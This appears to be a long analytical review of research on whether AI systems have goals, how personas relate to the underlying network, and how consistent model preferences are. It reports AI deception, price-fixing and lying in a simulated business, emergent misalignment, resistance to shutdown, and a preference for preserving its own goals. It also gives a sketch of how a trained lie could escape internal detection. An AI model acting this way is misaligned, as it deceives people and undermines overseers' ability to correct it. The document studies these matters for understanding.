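Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. Bostrom's paperclip example appears in much of the writing about dangerous AI, and the network probably produced the secret that an AI in such a story would have. Because the prompt required a secret, the episode is poor evidence that Claude has a secret goal. It is better evidence that a model can produce convincing reasoning about a goal it did not have a moment earlier, which should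 worry anyone who hopes to learn a system's goals by reading its reasoning. Even a goal invented on the spot could be dangerous if the character had access to tools.

### Whether anything besides the Assistant has aims

When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The Assistant, the character the model plays, may have been the only thing in the system pursuing that profit. Marks and colleagues describe several other possible sources of agency but leave open whether any exist.

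| View | What else might steer the output | What it could do to the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The network itself, with aims that may be quite alien | Override it, or stop playing it |
| Router | A simple mechanism that picks which character to play | Replace it with another character |
| Unfaithful actor | A second human-like character who is pretending to be the Assistant | Distort the part for its own ends |
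| Narrative | The kind of story the network takes itself to be telling | Corrupt it, as the plot requires |
| Operating system | Nothing | Nothing, apart from errors in the simulation |

People who work on AI often draw a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. On the shoggoth view, the network plays the Assistant for reasons of its own, so developers could give the Assistant excellent values and still be in danger. On the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator, so to make an AI assistant safe, developers need only give one character good intentions.

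The router view allows for aims that no character has. If post-training rewards a system for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that holds the user's attention, although none of them cares about doing so. The network could even deceive users without playing a character who lies. If developers train a system to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the network might learn to play someone who knows the results and lies, or it might learn to switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. A search for signs of lying inside the network would probably detect the first strategy but miss the second.

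The behavior of networks outside a conversation gives some evidence against a strong shoggoth view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting that marks a user's message. It continued the text as though the request were a line in a data file, as a base model might, and showed no sign of goals of its own. A network hiding its aims could behave the same way, though a request for a cat poem gives it little reason to hide them.

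### A coin that favours the harmless task

Another of their tests provides stronger evidence against the view that the model is a neutral simulator. They wrote a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, such as a probability problem if it lands heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. Since the next word is still the user's, a neutral predictor should give heads and tails about the same chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, it favoured whichever result led to the task the Assistant preferred, while its base model stayed close to even.

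Jord Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test in September on three families of open models, using 400 versions that varied the task order and the side of the coin. The base models mostly gave the two results nearly equal probability. After post-training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the harmless result a probability of about 83%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave it 54%. The bias generally grew with model size, although one small Gemma model was slightly biased the other way.

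Nguyen could also see when the bias appeared, because the developers of the OLMo models publish copies from each stage of training. In the version for ordinary conversation, the bias rose sharply at the stage where the model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. A related model went through the same stages, but its pairs compared the quality of reasoning rather than the Assistant's conduct, and it never developed the bias.

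The bias doesn't seem to come from the models learning what users are like in post-training. Safety training contains many harmful requests, so it should make a model expect more of them, but these models expect fewer. Nguyen also tested models with emergent misalignment, which had been trained on harmful answers to ordinary requests. In the Llama model, training on risky financial advice reduced the probability of the harmless result from 54% to just under 42%, so the prediction about the user changed along with the Assistant.

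Post-trained networks therefore do not seem to be neutral outside the Assistant's own lines. Nguyen gives two explanations but cannot tell from the results which is correct. The Assistant's traits may leak into the other characters, in which case the goals still belong to a character. Or post-training may have given the predictor itself a preference, in which case we can no longer separate the character from the network that plays it. Nguyen suggests training models to play very different characters and checking whether the bias changes with the character. Neither explanation much supports the idea of a shoggoth with alien goals, because the preference found outside the Assistant's lines was the Assistant's own.

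Other work also suggests that the Assistant has become more than one character among many. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are continuing their own output, while base models cannot. It interprets this as the models recognising the Assistant, the nearest thing they have to a self. Yet much of the raw material for the Assistant is present before post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could detect emotional content in base models as accurately as in post-trained ones.

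### What heavier reinforcement learning might change

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in a model that isn't playing a character. Networks that started with random weights and trained without human games have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. They weren't trained on stories either, so whatever aims they had did not come from fictional characters.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why chatbots may be different. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already has, though they cite studies on both sides. Second, a network that can already simulate people with goals can easily earn its reward by simulating the right person. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb into a bat's wing and a whale's flipper instead of growing a new limb.

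Some evidence suggests that this still held in 2025 for modest amounts of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, for writing insecure code or giving bad advice. The reward was a single number, which didn't specify what sort of character the model should play. Even so, the resulting models became broadly misaligned, and in their written reasoning they sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

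Both reasons become weaker as developers do more of this training. More training leaves more room for abilities that the base model never had. The tasks may also become ones that no person in a book could do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from their sensors. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that mild reinforcement learning may look like selecting a persona, but that the idea breaks down completely under strong reinforcement learning, because the training favours whatever earns reward, whether or not a human-like character would do it. The essay does not establish at what point this would happen. Marks and colleagues had not found their model any less useful during 2025, when post-training grew considerably, but that was their impression and not a measurement.

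Researchers could measure it by repeating the experiment with the stories on copies of a model from successive stages of a long run of reinforcement learning. If the Assistant is still a character like the others, stories about friendly people and crows should keep affecting it. If they affect it less and less while the system gets better at its work, something other than a character is probably producing more of the system's behavior. That could be a shoggoth, but training could also change the Assistant itself until it no longer resembled anyone in the training text, as a flipper no longer resembles a leg. Its goals would then have started out as a character's, but knowing how people behave would help us less and less to understand what they had become.

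## The view that AI systems have purposes, but not their own

A coding assistant may really be trying to make the tests pass, whether the network or the Assistant does the trying. Even so, it seems different from a hungry cat trying to get into a cupboard, because the cat itself needs the food, while it is the programmer who needs the tests to pass. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of his paper in the journal *Mind & Language*, Nicholas Shea (2026) argues that this difference is deep. He thinks that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, do have purposes, but that for now these come from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own.

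### Beds, squirrels and coding assistants

The contrast goes back to Aristotle. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains that for Aristotle a natural thing has the source of its characteristic changes within itself. An oak grows, feeds itself and reproduces because of what it is. A bed has a purpose only because people make it and use it for sleeping, and if it breaks, someone else has to repair it. Fourie classes advanced AI systems with the bed, however complicated their feedback loops, because designers, trainers and users impose and maintain the systems' ends.

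But a bed does nothing to fulfil its purpose, whereas the assistant tries another repair when one fails. Shea therefore needs to explain how a system can actively pursue a purpose that isn't its own. He bases his explanation on how purposes arise. In nature, he writes, this happens "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and current AI lacks that synergy.

Shea's earlier book, *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), suggests how such a synergy could work. Organisms bring about certain outcomes in a wide range of circumstances, and these tend to be outcomes that natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival has reinforced. A squirrel, for example, buries nuts, and digs somewhere else if the ground is frozen. The nuts feed it through the winter, so it survives to bury more the following autumn. Its ancestors also left offspring partly because they buried nuts. The outcome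 of the squirrel's behaviour therefore helps to explain why the squirrel exists and behaves as it does.

A company keeps a coding assistant running, usually because customers pay, so passing tests doesn't sustain the assistant in the way that nuts sustain a squirrel. Training complicates the comparison, since the assistant behaves as it does partly because passing tests earned rewards, which looks like a similar loop. But passing tests earned rewards only because the developers decided that it should, and they could have rewarded something else, whereas nobody decided that nuts would keep squirrels alive.

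Shea thinks AI systems lack purposes of their own even when they start pursuing goals that nobody intended. For example, one agent collected keys and ignored the chests it was trained to open. This goal wasn't the agent's own, even though its designers didn't want it, because it was a by-product of rewards they had set up and the keys did nothing to keep the agent going. "Imposed" is an awkward word for a goal that nobody meant to impose. It would be more accurate to say that the goal came from a process that other people ran for their own ends.

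Shea does not restrict purposes of one's own to living things in principle. He says that their source is "not organocentric", that AI systems could start to acquire them, and that there are tiny hints of this already. If the squirrel is a good guide, this makes sense, because nothing in the loop between its behaviour and its survival obviously requires cells. (He would prefer developers to keep AI systems as tools.)

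### Goals that grow out of staying alive

Other writers tie goals more closely to life. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell describes agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own, and thinks that all organisms can be genuine causes of change. The enactive tradition in cognitive science, which explains minds through the way organisms actively engage with their surroundings, offers the best-developed version of the idea. It draws on the work of the biologist Francisco Varela and on autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually produces and maintains itself.

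Frank (2026) uses Varela's distinction between two ways of studying agency in *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?* Under the logic of control, we look at a thing from outside, as an engineer would, and ask what its parts are and how they interact. Varela proposed the logic of autonomy for things that create and maintain themselves. Frank counts every living thing as an autonomous agent that makes its own goals and acts on its own behalf.

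A bacterium shows how goals could arise this way. Its membrane holds together the chemicals it needs, reactions among those chemicals repair the membrane, and the reactions run on food such as sugar. If the sugar runs out, the bacterium falls apart. So more sugar is better for the bacterium, whatever an observer thinks, and when it swims towards sugar it acts on a standard that comes from its own needs.

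*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that an agent's organisation must produce the constraints through which it continues to act, as the bacterium produces its membrane. It also argues that neither persistence nor a flow of energy makes something an agent. A whirlpool in a bath keeps its shape while the water drains, but it does not produce the bath or the plughole that shape it. In conventional machines, repair and goals still come mainly from outside.

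Two questions from *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) help compare AI systems with organisms. Can the system evaluate its own behaviour, and do the standards for success come from the system itself?

| System | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do the standards come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No, people compare its answers with labels | The people who chose the labels |
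| Thermostat | In a minimal way, by comparing the temperature with a set point | Whoever set the temperature |
| System in reinforcement learning | To some extent, using feedback on its actions | The developers who defined the reward |
| Bacterium | Yes, on the enactive view | Its need to maintain itself |

Formosa and colleagues also draw on this tradition and contrast a bacterium's constant adjustments with AI systems that stay within "pre-programmed objectives". That description suits a thermostat better than a language model, but the enactive argument requires only that the standards for success come from somewhere other than the system's need to keep going, whether or not anybody programmed them.

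### The footballer's sub-goals

The philosopher Tom Cochrane made a popular version of the argument in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He holds that perceiving and thinking are tasks performed in pursuit of a goal, so whether an AI agent has a mind depends on whether it has goals of its own. A thermostat regulates the temperature, but only to serve the goals of the people who use it. Cochrane accepts that AI agents come up with complex and unexpected sub-goals, but thinks these are "literally meaningless" apart from the aims that humans set.

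Cochrane's example is a footballer who tries to run past a defender. The run makes sense only because the player wants to score, and scoring is just making a ball cross a line unless someone is playing football. Without the larger goal, the player's movements are mere activity. He thinks that in living things the larger goals come from caring about something, such as satisfying hunger, and that they can care because their mental activity develops out of the processes that continually rebuild their bodies and keep them alive.

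The example shows that a sub-goal needs a larger goal, but not that the larger goal must have started with the player. A boy who plays only because his father signed him up still runs past the defender in order to score. Similarly, a coding assistant's search for the function that reads dates makes sense as part of making the tests pass, even though the programmer set that task.

Cochrane also says that we should call a program an agent only if its goals don't need a human behind them. Suppose that the programmer starts the assistant on Friday afternoon, then resigns, and the company abandons the software. Nobody wants the tests to pass any more, but the assistant keeps editing and retesting all weekend. We would still predict its next step by supposing that it was trying to pass the tests. A human started the pursuit but isn't needed to sustain it. Cochrane could answer that this is now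 mere activity, like a player dribbling round an empty pitch after the referee has called off the match. But to deny that the assistant has a goal at all, he has to rely on his claim about caring and life, which the football example doesn't support.

### Whether human goals are any more our own

Human goals also come from outside, as Jeff Sebo's remark about biology and upbringing suggests. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, evolution gave organisms an immense variety of "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection by favouring what has tended to promote fitness. Hunger and pain are examples. If goals that came from outside could not be one's own, people would have few or no goals of their own.

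A creature can have purposes of its own even if its maker had purposes in making it. One might object that developers build AI systems because they want something from them, whereas evolution has no purposes, so our basic desires were never a means to anyone else's ends. *Machine Intentions* describes a related puzzle that troubles sceptics about robots, which is how an artefact could act of its own accord if its design completely determines its purpose. But farmers bred border collies to herd sheep for the farmers' benefit, and when a collie tries to round up the children at a picnic, it would be odd to say that the desire to herd them is really the farmers'.

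The ability to examine and change goals may matter to whether they are one's own, but it can't be what gives a bacterium its own goals, since bacteria don't examine anything. It does distinguish current AI systems from an adult who has thought hard about what to value. Formosa and colleagues compare these systems to people formed by a strongly oppressive upbringing, because training imposes the systems' "values" and the systems can't critically revise them. But Formosa and colleagues require critical reflection only for full autonomy.

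Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as internal control*, suggest that outside guidance is normal, because larger structures called fields guide everything that is goal-directed. A bacterium swimming towards sugar, for example, follows a chemical gradient that lies outside it. Something becomes an agent when its internal organisation gives it a degree of control. On this view, organisms and AI systems differ only in degree, and it remains open whether a particular organism has more control than a particular AI system.

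The most promising difference seems to be that organisms have something at stake. Collies and people have bodies that must keep themselves going, and most of their drives developed to help them do so. Some people object that trained networks are "grown" as well, and that a data centre has a metabolism because it consumes energy. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) replies that training adjusts the weights on hardware that stays the same, while an embryo builds its own body, and that the hardware has no stake in whether the algorithm survives.

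This account has trouble with human goals that don't help anyone to survive. *Interrogating artificial agency* reports the strict biological position that a system's goals are its own because they help to keep it alive. That explains eating well, practising the piano less well, and a hunger strike very badly. Barandiaran and Rama offer a broader version in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. On their view, the organisation of an organism's perception and movement also maintains itself, and a goal is a temporary state towards which that activity tends. Practising the piano could then count as a person's own goal because it maintains skills and habits, though it is harder to say the same of a hunger strike.

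But if habits can sustain themselves in the relevant way, metabolism is no longer obviously essential. *Interrogating artificial agency* also describes attempts to generalize from metabolism to principles that a life-like system could satisfy. So as the biological account makes more room for ordinary human goals, it moves closer to Shea's position that machines could in principle have goals of their own.

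### Systems that maintain themselves or set their own tasks

An AI system can resist being switched off without maintaining itself in the way that organisms do. Bostrom's paperclip maker would resist because staying on lets it make more paperclips, and it would shut itself down if that produced more. On the enactive view, an organism, by contrast, has its goals because pursuing them helped it to stay alive.

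We can imagine AI systems that are closer to the squirrel. Suppose a company gives thousands of coding assistants their own bank accounts and leaves them to sell repairs and pay for their own servers. Assistants that run out of money stop running, while those that make enough pay for copies of themselves with small changes to the weights. After some years, passing tests would help explain why the surviving assistants existed and why they tried to pass tests. The company would have started this process, but farmers also started the process that led to collies, and collies seem to have purposes of their own.

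An enactivist may object that technicians still repair the servers, but organisms also depend on others. A tapeworm relies on its host for food and shelter, and most people rely on farmers. A stricter enactivist could insist that the system must physically build its own parts, but would need to explain why building them matters more than paying for them. Until someone does, such a population of assistants looks like a plausible case of AI systems with purposes of their own.

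Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, describes a study by MIT researchers in which thirteen agents called Eko, each running on Claude Opus 4.7, explored a virtual island without a specific task. The agents began to invent challenges for themselves, and the researchers say this has the hallmarks of play.

The result is a problem for Cochrane's view, because the agents had no assigned task that the challenges could be part of. He could call their behaviour mere activity, but children's games often have no further aim either. The result is weaker evidence that the agents had purposes of their own in Shea's sense. Language models learn from many stories about people who amuse themselves when they have nothing to do, so the agents may have been playing such characters. Nothing in this description suggests that the challenges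 helped to keep the agents that invented them going. The evidence would be stronger if the agents stuck to their challenges when doing so put them at a disadvantage, or returned to them after the researchers had assigned other work.

Some writers reject the division between organisms and machines altogether.

- *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* treats purpose as something that emerges in computation from self-regulation and coherent feedback. This needs a further condition to exclude thermostats, which also regulate something by feedback.
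- Levin (2026), in *Ingressing Minds*, calls the distinction between organisms and machines artificial, because patterns from a non-physical realm, like that of mathematical truths, shape both to varying degrees. Few people who doubt that AI has purposes will find that premise easier to accept.
- Haseltine (2026), in *A New Form Of Life*, maintains that AI is alive by any working definition drawn from biology. But an enactivist's argument depends on self-maintenance, so what would matter is whether AI systems maintain themselves, whatever we call them.

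Better evidence may come soon. The University of Auckland's *Could AI develop goals of its own?* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Matthew Egbert has joined a three-year, \$7 million programme on how agency arises in living systems and whether artificial systems could have it.

### How hard a system pursues an imposed goal

Having purposes that aren't its own doesn't make an AI system safe. In the earlier calculation, the paperclip maker has the same reason to resist its developers whether they chose the goal of making paperclips or the system did. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise links the difficulty of governing a system to how robustly it encodes preferred states and pursues them across contexts.

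Fourie explains the point with Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity. A saw has to be made of something hard if it is to cut wood, even though cutting wood is the carpenter's purpose and not the saw's. Similarly, an AI system may need to stay in operation and keep its access to resources to achieve an imposed end over a long period. Fourie adds that similar behaviour can also arise when training, users' requests and the surrounding infrastructure interact in ways that nobody planned.

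He concludes that we should manage these tendencies as features of advanced AI instead of expecting technical fixes to eliminate them. That seems only partly right. Whether the tendencies must arise depends on the system's goal, how long it pursues that goal and its surroundings, and developers have some control over all three. For example, a coding assistant with one hour to fix a few tests would gain little from acquiring a second data centre.

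Hossaini thinks that where a system's purposes come from does matter for safety. He sees the more immediate threat as biological-style agency emerging in digital systems, which would not require high intelligence, since bacteria, slime moulds and insects had robust agency long before anything could think. The worry is reasonable, because an assistant can finish an imposed task and stop, while a bacterium has to keep acting to stay alive. The population of self-funding assistants might be very hard to get rid of for this reason. But a computer worm also spreads from machine to machine, and its author gave it that purpose. The danger comes from persistence and copying, which are common in systems with purposes of their own but also possible without them.

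The same distinction is a problem for Manifund's *Teleology, agential risks, and AI well-being*, a funding proposal for a way to tell which AI systems genuinely "give a damn" about their goals. The proposal aims to identify both systems that might be dangerous and systems that might deserve moral consideration. If the conscript is a good comparison, one test can't identify both, because a system that cares about nothing could still pursue a dangerous goal competently.

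### Responsibility and moral standing

Shea's view gives more support to conclusions about responsibility. If an AI agent's purposes come from its developers and users, then those developers and users are the obvious people to ask about the harm it does. Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar conclusion about law in *The Phantom Agent*. They treat AI systems as agents without legal personhood, whose conduct the law can attribute to identifiable humans or companies through existing doctrines. One of these is *respondeat superior*, which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

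Employers are liable for what their employees do, and owners for dogs that bite, even though employees and dogs have purposes of their own. So companies could still be responsible for AI systems that acquired their own purposes. Shea's view also doesn't settle how to divide the blame between a developer and a user, especially for a goal that neither intended.

Having its own purposes isn't enough to make an agent blameworthy, either. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts for its own purposes, but we don't blame it, because it can't guide its behaviour by moral requirements. They allow that a future AI system might have a limited form of moral agency, even without consciousness.

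As for moral standing, if nothing is at stake for a coding assistant when its tests fail, the failure is not in itself bad for it, and we don't wrong it by cancelling the job. This is a good reason not to infer that an AI system has interests just because it pursues goals persistently. But having purposes of one's own may not be what gives a being moral standing. On the enactive view, a bacterium has them, and hardly anyone thinks we wrong bacteria by taking antibiotics. Formosa and colleagues hold that moral standing of this kind requires consciousness, which is a separate question from where a system's purposes came from. If an AI system could suffer, we would have reason not to make it suffer, even if a company had given it all its purposes.

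## Whether a model's preferences are consistent

If AI systems come to pursue goals more coherently as they grow more capable, larger language models should make choices that come closer to fitting a single ranking of outcomes. We might expect more contradictions if the models only reproduce patterns in the writing of people who disagree with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by having models choose between pairs of outcomes. The larger models' choices fitted a ranking well, and the researchers concluded that value systems had already emerged in AI. Later studies mostly find that models have something like a ranking, but cast doubt on how exact it is and how much it affects what models do.

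### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

The researchers used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only the letter as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the two options to measure how often the model chose each outcome.

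They then fitted a formula that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as varying from one comparison to the next, around a mean $\mu$ and with variance $\sigma^2$. The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

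where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5. The model should then choose the kayak with probability $\Phi(1)$, or about 0.84. If \$10 has a mean of −1 and the same variance, the model should choose the horse over \$10 just as often, and the kayak over \$10 about 98% of the time. We can make that last prediction without ever asking the model about kayaks and \$10. Mazeika and colleagues judged the fit by how well it predicted choices, and it did better for larger models.

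Cycles also became rarer as models grew larger. A model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as an expected-utility maximiser would. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

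Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. We would expect this if capable AI wants to preserve its goals, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

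### What a good fit shows

A program could always pick the outcome whose description comes first alphabetically. Its choices would never be circular, and a utility function would fit them perfectly, but we would not conclude that the program valued the outcomes it picked. So a good fit shows that something stable determines the choices, and we need other evidence to tell whether that is anything like a value.

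Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to read an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity, and the probes worked better in larger models. This is some evidence, but a representational realist will want more, because a probe might also be able to read an outcome's alphabetical position, even if that had no effect on the model's choices. In the Othello experiment, the researchers changed the representation and saw the moves change. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to this when they retrained a small Llama model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6% on test questions. But that trained the model's answers directly, so it doesn't show that the utilities the probes found were causing them.

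A few cycles don't show that a model lacks a ranking, either. If an agent with the utilities in the kayak example chose once from each of the three pairs, its choices would form a cycle about 4% of the time, only because its utilities vary a little.

Forcing a choice also makes it hard to see gaps in a model's preferences, like that of Thornley's programmer, who had no preference between jobs in Lisbon and Oslo. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and \$3,000, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the car over \$1,000, and \$10,000 over the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking "A" as an expression of indifference, and the utilities fit better when they counted such answers as ties. But it could equally be a gap. Offering \$3,100 instead would help distinguish the two. If the car and \$3,000 were exactly equal, the extra \$100 should tip the choice,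 so if GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders, a gap would be more likely. The difference matters in practice because Thornley's proposal for AI that doesn't mind being shut down depends on such gaps.

### When a model can decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that much of what looks like a preference comes from how researchers ask the question. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

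They also had models judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, for example one more individualist and the other more collectivist. Asking a model to give its reasons first made a significant difference on three of the six cultural dimensions. Changing its role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach also made a difference on three, but only one of these was also affected by asking for reasons.

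Mazeika and colleagues had found much more stability. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and phrasing, and put the questions after long stretches of code and other text from software repair tasks. GPT-4o's utilities barely changed. Both results can be right, because some outcomes on the list are far apart in value, such as saving a child from a terminal illness and receiving \$10. A typing error is unlikely to reverse that choice, so the ranking as a whole can look stable even if many close choices change.

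Khan and colleagues re-tested the earlier result about lives in different countries, but not the cycles, the fit or the trend with model size. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle every time. On a four-point scale without a middle, it again valued some countries' lives more than others. They averaged its ratings rather than calculating exchange rates. Their result is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4o has a considered view that Japanese lives are worth more, but it has little bearing on whether the model's other choices fit a ranking.

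A model may also answer "no preference" between human lives only because it has learned to give that answer. Suppose a clinic used the model to decide which of two similar patients to call first, and the software accepted only a name. If the model kept choosing patients of one nationality, it would do harm, even though it would have answered "no preference" if the software had allowed it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that allowing neutral answers can make models look either more or less consistent. For each of 24 models, they ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, once by asking the model which of two values mattered more and once by having it decide what to do in 3,000 dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to choose every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when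 the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions comparing two values, which removed its weakest preferences.

When models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. This drop is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it may seem, because the rankings excluded neutral answers and some models gave few other answers. A neutral answer such as "it depends" is also a sensible response to the question of whether honesty matters more than privacy.

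### Better versions of the same outcome

A stricter test is whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and checked whether the model chose the ladder's outcome at least as often at each step up.

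In an invented example, a ladder describes increasingly strong protection for a coral reef, and the other outcome is free entry to a museum. A model would fail if it chose the reef 50% of the time at the fourth step but 48% at the fifth. On average, models passed in only 59.5% of cases, even though they picked the better step 97% of the time when comparing two steps of the same ladder directly. So they often picked the better step in a direct comparison but chose it less often than the worse step when each was compared with the other outcome.

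Larger models did not reliably do better. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3% of the time. Reasoning before answering helped five of the six models that the researchers tested with and without it. Models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion, and most consistent about protecting life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be faithfully reproducing disagreements in their training text, which would fit the view that models mostly pass on what people have written.

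The pass rate is a questionable measure of consistency, however. A model whose choices ignored the improvements would pass, because its curve would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its curves were notably flat, and it showed a clear upward trend less often than any other model. The test is also too strict in one respect, since one small dip is enough to fail. Most models' choices did move in the right direction, and the step on the ladder helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. The results fit a rough ranking with many local reversals better than either an exact utility function or no preferences at all.

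### Human inconsistency

People don't fit an exact utility function either, as the Allais paradox shows. But they seldom violate transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes such violations as relatively scarce in both humans and animals. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared motives in pairs and could also call them equally important. About 60% had no violations, and the average violation rate was 4%.

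Large models' cycle rate of under 1% does not show that they are more consistent than students. The students had three possible answers to each question, so 14 of the 27 possible patterns for three motives broke the rule, compared with two of eight in a forced choice. The students were also comparing a few motives that may have mattered about equally to them, whereas many of the models' choices were easy.

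How many people count as inconsistent also depends on how we treat variation in their answers. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised an earlier paper, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, for classifying people with an index that did not come from any model of how choices vary. One of the standard criteria they used instead is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that a person's majority choices don't form a circle. Thurstone's formula always satisfies it, because the mean utilities are ordinary numbers and can't form a circle.

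People are sensitive to context as well. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models decided whether to buy a premium product. They chose it more often when the purchase was described as a special treat or when they paid with a gift card, and similar cues affect human shoppers in the same direction. Across the cues, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the cue suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. This sort of inconsistency can't show that models have no preferences unless it also shows that people have none.

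We can't tell from Khan and colleagues' survey results how much worse the models are than people, because they compared the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with how much people's answers shift when the same list of answers is reversed. They might answer that people don't change their politics when someone reverses the list, but their comparison doesn't test that.

### Predicting decisions from a belief

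Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. An assistant that turns down a bet may dislike gambling, or may expect to lose. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tried to identify models' beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about how likely the event was and others calling for a decision that depended on it.

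If a model has a belief about the patient, one number between 0 and 1 should account for all its answers. Smolin and Wilder estimated that number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Some of the questions described the same decision in three ways. The model should act if the probability is above 20%, or if missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or if a bet wins four points when the event happens and loses one when it doesn't. In general, if the ratio is $r$, someone who wants the best average result should act when the probability is above

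$$t = \frac{1}{r+1}$$

and $r = 4$ gives 20%. Weaker models often wanted a higher probability before they would bet than before they would act on the equivalent rule. The strongest model's thresholds were close to the correct ones however the researchers described the decision. For the best models, a single question about the probability also gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

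For an interpretationist, this is strong evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about questions like these. It is much weaker evidence that they have values. In twelve of the thirteen decisions the model was told what was at stake, so a model with no preferences of its own could do perfectly by following the instructions. The beliefs were also not entirely fixed. In two models that wrote out reasoning before answering, about half of the variation in their answers to the same case depended on which reasoning they had written.

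In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring a model's own values. They had models make medical diagnoses without telling them how bad each mistake would be, then used the decisions to infer how the models weighed one kind of mistake against another. For instance, a model that diagnoses an illness whenever it thinks the chance is above 20% is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm (leaving aside its option to pass the case on). The models were fairly consistent, but they described their own trade-offs poorly and had trouble adopting different ones on request. A hospital would therefore learn more about how cautious its assistant is by studying its decisions than by asking it.

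### Whether the rankings guide action

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose a task and then start on it. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles in their preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for hypothetical outcomes. On professional tasks, this trend largely disappeared once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position in the list.

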